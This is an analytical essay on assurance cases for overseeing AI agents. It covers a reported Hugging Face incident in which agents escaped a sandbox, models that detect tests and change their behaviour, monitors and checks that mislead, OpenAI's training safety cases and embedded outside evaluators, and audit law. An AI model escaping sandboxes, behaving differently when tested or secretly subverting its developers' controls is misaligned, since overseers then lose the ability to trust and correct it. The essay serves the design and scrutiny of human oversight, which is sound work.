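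In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI couldn't rely on its agents to behave well, and a conventional guard also failed when they escaped from a sandbox. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxing isn't enough by itself. The company depends more on sandboxes and monitoring during training. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI gives more weight to its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. That is reasonable only if the evidence of alignment has become much stronger by then, but National Law Review points out that advanced models can sometimes detect a test and change their behaviour.

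A firm that buys its agents usually can't inspect how the developer trained the model, but it can often isolate the few actions that would do serious harm. Its argument should therefore rely as little as possible on the model behaving well.

### Confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, whose ideas led to STPA, made this criticism of safety cases in 2011 and recommended looking for ways the system is unsafe. In a well-known example, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

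Defenders of assurance cases can reply that this was a bad case, and that a good one must list its defeaters and answer each of them. That helps, but authors may list only the defeaters they can easily answer. The engineer who designed the firm's mail server probably won't think of the route around it, because if he had, he would have closed it.

Someone else should therefore write the defeaters. That person could start from the unsafe commands in the firm's STPA, which would use Leveson's method in the kind of document she criticised. The firm could also pay an outsider for every defeater that turns out to be true.

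### Checks that mislead

A check can mislead even a sceptical author if it doesn't measure what it seems to. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a software platform that handles scheduling, payroll and other work for a healthcare practice. The platform's operator had no formal training in software engineering and couldn't have built it alone. One AI agent wrote the code for each change, a separately started agent reviewed it, and the operator then tried the change in a private test version and decided whether it went live. The agents couldn't reach the practice's real data.

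The researchers interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records. They found several failures in the checks:

- Backup monitors confirmed that certain steps had occurred, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result.
- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

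The third failure, in which checks silently stop running, is easy to overlook because the pass rate can leave those checks out. Suppose a firm has 100 checks, ten have stopped running and 89 of the other 90 pass. The report shows a pass rate of 98.9%, although only 89 of the 100 checks passed.

Trying out changes worked well for behaviour the operator could see, such as a page that didn't load properly. The clearest failures concerned things she could learn about only from software, including backups and whether an audit had run. She told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," and she had faults recreated to see whether the tests would fail. Her checks also covered 69 of 84 items from four outside security references that nobody had consulted when building the checks.

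The study covers one operator on one platform. She helped create the system and may have judged it kindly, although Ferris and Bonilla compared her account with the records where they could. The study can't show how common such failures are, or whether her methods reduced defects. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the model that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots.

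Still, the failures suggest that in any assurance case, someone has to check the evidence a supervised system produces about itself against a source the system can't influence. An assessor can check a backup by restoring it, and can check the invented firm's 99.9% coverage by comparing the monitor's count of sessions with the number in the billing records. An employee can also do these checks, as long as the agents can't alter the records.

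The public has a similar problem with figures that developers publish. In late 2026, OpenAI released figures on how well its successive models predict text, as a step towards a shared measure of progress. The figures come from the company's internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

### Which changes void which evidence

Each piece of evidence in the case depends on conditions that the firm may later change. If the firm has written down its assumptions, it can see which tests to repeat:

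| Change | Evidence it voids | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | The monitor's recall and false alarm rate, the stop drills and the bypass test | Reviewers' results on replayed cases, for the faults those cases contain |
| Wider permissions | The list of hazards, the bypass test and the stop drills | Reviewers' results on the old kinds of request |
| Higher volume | The staffing calculation, the review times and seeded tests at the old workload | The permission limit, if someone has tested it under load |
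| Fewer staff | The same results as higher volume, and any drill that relied on the missing people | The monitor's recall |
| A safeguard switched off | Every result that counted on it, including how many harmful requests reach a reviewer | Tests of layers that work without it |

Once the evidence is void, the firm no longer knows whether its claim is true. The oversight hasn't necessarily become worse, and the new model may be safer than the old one. Until the firm repeats the tests, it can give the new model narrower permissions or hold more of its actions for review.

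OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models and, where the risk comes from getting round oversight, some models it uses internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company will reconsider the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. Both of these triggers concern the model or its connections. The invented firm also needs triggers for staff changes, because a week of resignations can leave it without working oversight even if the software hasn't changed.

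A firm can't repeat a three-month test after every small update. It could set limits in advance, such as 11 requests an hour per reviewer, and repeat the relevant test whenever it exceeds a limit. It should also run all the tests once a year to catch gradual changes.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each level of AI capability brings new complexity, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

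OpenAI's training safety guidelines call for live monitoring with high recall, alerts to a person on call, and tamper-proof records of the agents' activity, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, adds that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be held accountable for the safety case in their performance appraisals.

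The automatic pause is the most useful of these for human oversight because it works even if the person on call is asleep. The vetoes could counter confirmation bias, but everyone who holds one works for OpenAI. Before the July incident, a veto would have helped only if one of the executives who reportedly put the release schedule first had used it.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and it required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It also announced a "Control Room" that can stop model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order, though people still have to give the order. The August rule had set no limit on how long a stop could take. An outsider could test the 35-second figure, along with the August rule's two half-hour limits, by staging a violation at three in the morning and timing the response.

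### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outsiders work inside their companies as "embedded evaluators". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first. OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations on 16 November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out most of OpenAI's terms. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) describes what each organisation will examine.

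| Evaluator | Who pays | Access | What it may publish | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's, including training and staff | Standards not settled | How Anthropic builds and deploys its models |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Apparently OpenAI | Six people for four months, with agreed models, periods, questions and staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether their reasoning would reveal it |
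| METR, at OpenAI | Unclear | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. A second assessment, of the monitors, awaits agreement |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models, tests, safety-case documents and staff for six weeks | Findings, except on models used only internally | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough |
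| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Unclear | Models' inner workings during training | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Causes of undesired behaviour |

Several of the evaluators can run their own experiments as well as review paperwork. But the experiments at OpenAI test models and automated monitors. METR's second assessment may come closest to testing human oversight, since it would show what the monitors miss, though not what staff do when an alert arrives. thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and the 30-minute rule is one of those practices. Accenture's access would let it stage a test of this kind at Anthropic, if it chose to.

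Apollo's terms also limit what it can learn from OpenAI's staff. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. Apollo can't publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can say when a redaction or a refusal to confirm something has weakened its conclusions, so readers of the report can see where the evidence is incomplete.

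### Objections and replies

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's programme falls short of this. In the report, carried by WXPR as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. These gaps matter particularly for judging human oversight, because an assessor who could read the staff's messages in June might have learned that one team had already seen agents using a message board.

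Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI's own announcement supports another of the article's points, that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired also see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

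OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to more employees and will have access to some of its most sensitive tools. The lack of standards is a fair point about publication and confidentiality, but a weaker reply to the complaint about access, since Altman chose the standard himself.

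The disagreement became public in early December. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of withholding the access it had promised and of treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the audit. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer while talks were still going on. According to Chen, evaluators have access to the company's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and Apollo can ask for more.

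Neither man has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to say who is right. Both may be describing the same offer accurately. The largest run is still only one run, and a training run can't settle one of the claims Apollo has to assess, which is that models haven't tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

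Commercial ties are a separate worry. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, though Goodfire turned it down.

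Being paid by the company under review doesn't in itself disqualify an evaluator, since companies also pay their financial auditors. But an evaluator with a larger contract at stake could lose more than its fee by writing a harsh report. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting are unsettled, and says it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs. A company can still have some influence over an unpaid evaluation. METR recently assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

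### The accord and the law

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. If so, a company can work towards those commitments with assessments whose scope it has negotiated itself. Tom's Guide points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

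In early December, OpenAI proposed that companies be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. For the first level, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the requirement.

Legislators could take some of these decisions away from the companies. Illinois SB 315 and California's registry of auditors are the state measures to compare with the accord. For human oversight, the important question about any audit law is whether auditors must test how people respond or may just read the procedures. Courts can also demand evidence that a company would rather keep private. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

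The invented firm's clients can act without waiting for any of this. Together they can choose an assessor who sells the firm nothing else, and have the firm pay a fixed fee before the work starts. The assessor would stage transfers without warning the reviewers, read the network log directly and decide which staff to interview. The firm could keep details that would help an attacker out of the published report, but the report would have to include the catch rate, the number of cases and a list of anything the firm refused to show the assessor.
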